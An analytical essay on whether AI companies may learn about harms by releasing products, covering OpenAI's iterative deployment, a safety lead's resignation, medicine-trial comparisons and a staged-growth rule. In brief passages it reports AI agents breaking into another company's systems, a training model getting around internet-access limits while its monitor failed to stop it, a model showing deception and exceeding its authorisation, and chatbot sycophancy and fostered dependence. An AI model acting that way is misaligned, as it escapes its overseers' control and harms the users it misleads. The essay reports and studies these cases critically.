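Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, sets requirements for the product itself. These include referring children in crisis to help, alerting parents and checking users' ages. Common Sense Media says ChatGPT failed in these three areas. The law takes effect in July 2027, almost a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens.

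## Is it acceptable to learn about harms by releasing products?

Microsoft, Google, Character.AI and OpenAI learned about some harms from their users. OpenAI defends this as a principle it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches what happens, and uses the experience to make that system and the next one safer. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's launch safety reports, resigned and argued publicly that this approach was no longer good enough.

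### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing systems gradually in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a March 2025 post quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task a human can) to arrive suddenly, but now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. It thought the best way to make each system safe was to learn from the one before. OpenAI also argued that gradual releases give society time to adapt and let people benefit sooner.

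There is good evidence that companies learn from releasing products. People began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not planned for and no fixed set of test prompts would have revealed. Companies can also fix faults quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the faulty model's instructions within about three days of starting the rollout, far faster than a carmaker can recall a car.

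The argument about adaptation is weaker for harms that develop slowly. A bank that hears about AI-written fraud can change its security checks, but families can't adapt to a kind of dependence that nobody has described yet.

OpenAI's policy has changed since 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Altman wrote in February 2023 that the company wanted to deploy successive systems and learn from them, but would significantly change its plans if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits. In the 2025 post, OpenAI described its early caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's apparent power.

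Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the release was itself an example of iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post nudged OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Brundage's objection shows that the term can describe two different approaches. A company can release a little, study the results and then release more, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It can also release to everyone and fix what goes wrong, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when an update reached all users in two days. Companies can learn from real use either way, so the value of that learning doesn't justify choosing the faster approach.

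By September 2026 OpenAI had become more cautious with its most capable models, and it first gave GPT-6 Astra only to selected organisations.

### Robinson's objection

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October.

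Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the employee's central claim that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that those failures grow larger as systems become more capable.

The first half of the claim is nearly arithmetic. If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault is 46% over 12 launches and 95% over 60. But the risk accumulates for any company that keeps launching products, however carefully it tests them. The more specific problem with iterative deployment is that a company that expects to find faults after release has less reason to pay to find them earlier.

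The claim about scale fits some harms better than others. A model that can discover unknown software flaws can do more damage if misused than one that can only write spam. But capability has had no consistent effect on flattery and dependence. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance more often than GPT-5.2. For these harms, the growth in ChatGPT's audience better explains why a failure now affects more people.

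Most of Robinson's examples are not about consumer products. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes a later incident in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, as it was designed to. These are serious failures of control inside the company, but releasing its chatbots more slowly would not have prevented them. The sycophantic update of April 2025 is better evidence for his case against learning about harms from public releases.

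Robinson's best-known line, "the time for trial and error is over", is narrower than the headlines suggest. *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, from Asianet Newsable, includes the condition that precedes it, "If this is the situation". 爱范儿 explains that this refers to a situation described by Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, in which rapid progress creates a real risk of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly. A company may get no second attempt after such a failure, whereas it can usually try again after a bad chatbot update, even if a person harmed by the update may not get a second chance. So one can accept Robinson's conclusion about the most dangerous systems and still think some trial and error is acceptable in a consumer app.

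He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, and says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. But Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that those industries' methods came out of disasters that killed thousands of people. Those industries show how to learn more from each failure and keep a single mistake from becoming a disaster, but not how to avoid learning from failure altogether.

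Redundancy also depends on the checks failing for different reasons. If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both, but as many as 10% can if the checks share a blind spot. OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test shared one in April 2025, when both missed sycophancy. The expert testers were the more independent check, but managers overruled them.

Many readers attacked Robinson's motives instead of his argument. 爱范儿 quotes online comments suggesting that departing staff should disclose how much company stock they own, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. His motives may be a reason to check his account of OpenAI's culture, which outsiders cannot observe, but they are irrelevant to whether trial and error suits dangerous technology.

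### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also promised better security for research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

On 28 September 2026, five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, and that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

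OpenAI abandoned a planned launch of a new flagship model because of test results, which is good evidence that it does not leave everything for its users to discover. In April 2025, by contrast, it had launched an update despite its testers' unease.

The 2026 decision was easier, however, because the tests gave bad results on problems that OpenAI had already decided to measure. In 2025 the scores were good and only some experts objected. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore does not show what OpenAI would do today if a model passed its tests and pleased users but still seemed wrong to experts who had talked to it.

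Jain's reported remarks include no score or threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a slightly better model would have been released. One cancelled launch is also weak evidence of how many faults the tests miss. A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out the next day, which may mean that the tests could distinguish a safer model from a riskier one, or that OpenAI's pace of launches had hardly slowed.

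### Who decides what counts as a failure?

In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that the main weakness of current safety testing is that companies choose their own tests, including those that lead them to stop a launch. Luca Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the social effects of its algorithms, points out that an AI company runs its own evaluations, picks the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the result without needing anyone to confirm it. In his view, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both rely mainly on such self-assessment.

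He objects that, in iterative deployment, a company that alone decides what counts as a failure can release a product, watch it closely and still learn nothing about a harm it chose not to count.

Belli also doubts that voluntary openness lasts. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Two years later, Twitter ended free data access for academics, and in 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because only the user and the company can see a conversation.

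He prefers the approach of European food law, which defines what is safe, requires businesses to document their procedures, and has public authorities take samples to check. This is harder to do for flattery or emotional reliance, which have no agreed limit, than for bacteria in cheese, which a laboratory can count. Even the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about which replies to people in distress were desirable. A legal standard could start with clearer duties, such as giving a crisis resource to someone who says they plan to kill themselves.

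Outside testing can also do more than Belli's argument might suggest. Common Sense Media found that referrals were missing in ChatGPT for Teens, though only company data could show how many real teenagers were affected. European law will soon require audits and data access for ChatGPT, which should help establish that number.

### What users risk

OpenAI's point about quick fixes is strongest when the harm is reversible. A company can restore an old model within a day, but that doesn't undo the harm users have already suffered. Users lost nothing by laughing at ChatGPT's praise for a soggy cereal cafe, but someone who stopped taking a medicine on its advice might have lost their health before the rollback began. The company also has to notice a problem before it can fix it, and noticing GPT-4o's older sycophancy took months.

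Users have usually had little chance to give informed consent. Volunteers in Google's Search Labs chose to try AI Overviews, but people who searched Google after the launch in May 2024 got the summaries without asking for them. In April 2025 OpenAI told users to expect "subtle changes". Participants in a drug trial, by contrast, hear about the known risks first and can decline. Victims of fraud or fake images made with AI products have not consented to the risk at all.

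Volunteers differ from other users, which limits what a company can learn from them. A company could reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of users, explaining the risk, and randomly giving the new version to half of those who agree. The comparison between the halves would be fair, but it would still leave out the people who refused.

OpenAI is right that some problems appear only in real use, but finding them doesn't require releasing the product to everyone. A small trial would probably have exposed Bing's hostile replies, and replaying old conversations could have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. With Character.AI, studying teenagers for longer would have been more useful than studying more of them.

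Companies can learn some things from a wide release that they cannot learn from a small one. People began typing nonsense into Google to provoke absurd AI Overviews only after the first screenshots spread, and a one-in-a-million injury is likely to appear only once a product has millions of users. A company that wants to release widely for such reasons should be able to say what it expects to learn from the extra users.

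The people harmed by a mistake are seldom the ones who decided to risk it. The April 2025 update caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but users bore whatever harm it did. Families such as the Raines have had to go to court to seek damages. Customers can punish a company for rude or useless answers by leaving, but they may keep using a product that harms them in a way they enjoy. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come "from outside the company", and the consumer cases support him well on this point. Lawsuits can provide some of those incentives, though usually long after the harm.

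### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators also learn about some harms after a product goes on sale. A new medicine usually goes through three phases of human trials, starting with a few dozen people and ending with several hundred to a few thousand. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only a 26% chance of appearing in the trial. Regulators approve medicines despite this uncertainty and then collect reports of side effects from doctors and patients.

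A chatbot company could therefore reasonably say that no trial will find every harm. But before a medicine goes on sale, researchers have measured its effects on patients, and someone other than the manufacturer has judged whether the benefits justify the risks. Drug companies normally pay for their own trials, so company-run testing can be useful, but the important safeguard is that a regulator can reject the evidence.

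*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mainly by Google employees, borrows some of this structure for AI that answers health questions. It divides evaluation into work on the underlying model, work on the product, and monitoring after release. It suggests running a clinical pilot, a staged rollout or a silent shadow trial near the end of product development. In a shadow trial, the system handles real cases without its answers affecting anyone's care. The framework recommends that teams set pass marks for each phase according to the clinical risk.

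Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also think waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely to be enough, because people's questions change as they get used to a model. Google's experience with liver-test summaries supports this view. The framework is a proposal and includes no evidence that companies following it cause less harm.

AI products differ from medicines in several ways, some of which favour faster release. A company can withdraw software from everyone within a day, whereas a recalled tablet may stay in a bathroom cabinet for years. It is reasonable to ask for less evidence before release when the likely harm is minor and withdrawal would end it.

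Software also changes much more often. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, and an eight-week trial for each would have taken 40 weeks. Results on slow harms might arrive after the company had replaced the version it tested. But frequent change is a reason for more caution too, since a good safety record for one version may not apply to the next. American regulators partly solve this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting manufacturers get approval in advance for a specified range of changes. Only changes outside that range need a new review.

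A medicine is also approved for specific uses, while people ask a chatbot about anything. To deal with this, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues choose important tasks to test, such as a member of the public checking symptoms. That works only for tasks the company has thought of. If OpenAI had drawn up such a list in 2024, it might well have left out personal advice.

### Tying growth to evidence

One way to adapt the drug-trial idea to software is to let a product or feature reach more people only when there is evidence that it has been safe for those who already have it. The rule of three gives a simple version. Suppose n people use a new feature for eight weeks and none suffers a particular severe injury. The true rate is then at most about 3/n. If the company expands to k times as many people, the expected number of injuries over the next eight weeks is at most:

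kn × 3/n = 3k

The size of the first group cancels out, so the limit on expected injuries at the next stage depends only on how many times larger the company lets the audience become. The table applies this to growth from 10,000 users to 1.2 billion, with eight weeks of observation before each increase.

| Growth at each step | Most injuries to expect at the next stage | Increases needed | Total time |
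|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 17 | 136 weeks |
| 10 times | 30 | 6 | 48 weeks |
| 100 times | 300 | 3 | 24 weeks |

For a whole product, the slowest schedule is less restrictive than it looks. It would allow 1.2 billion weekly users after about two years and seven months, as the table shows, while ChatGPT took nearly four years to reach that number. The rule would have slowed ChatGPT much more at the start. Belli cites an estimate that it had 100 million monthly users after two months, whereas doubling from 10,000 on this schedule would have taken more than two years. The rule would also slow features that now launch to a large audience.

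The calculation assumes that the company notices every injury, that later users resemble earlier ones, and that the harm appears within eight weeks. It also works only for harms that normally don't happen without the product. For mental health crises and dependence, the company would need a comparison group instead.

The strongest objection to limiting a careful company's growth is that people may go to a careless one instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that one chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each year and its rival harms 5. If a limit pushes 100 million people to the rival, 4,000 more of them will be seriously harmed each year. People who go without any chatbot may also lose something, such as cheap support at night when nobody else is available. The objection is especially strong against a voluntary limit. It is weaker against a law covering every large provider, but people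 could still download a model or use a foreign service.

A narrower rule could answer much of the objection by covering only major changes, such as a companion that remembers users or a feature for teenagers, and exempting urgent safety repairs. People would keep the existing product while they waited, so they would have less reason to leave. But someone would have to decide which changes are major, and they should base that on how the new version behaves in tests, not on what the company expects users to notice. OpenAI expected users to find the April 2025 update fairly subtle, so it would probably have counted as minor under a rule based on the company's expectations.
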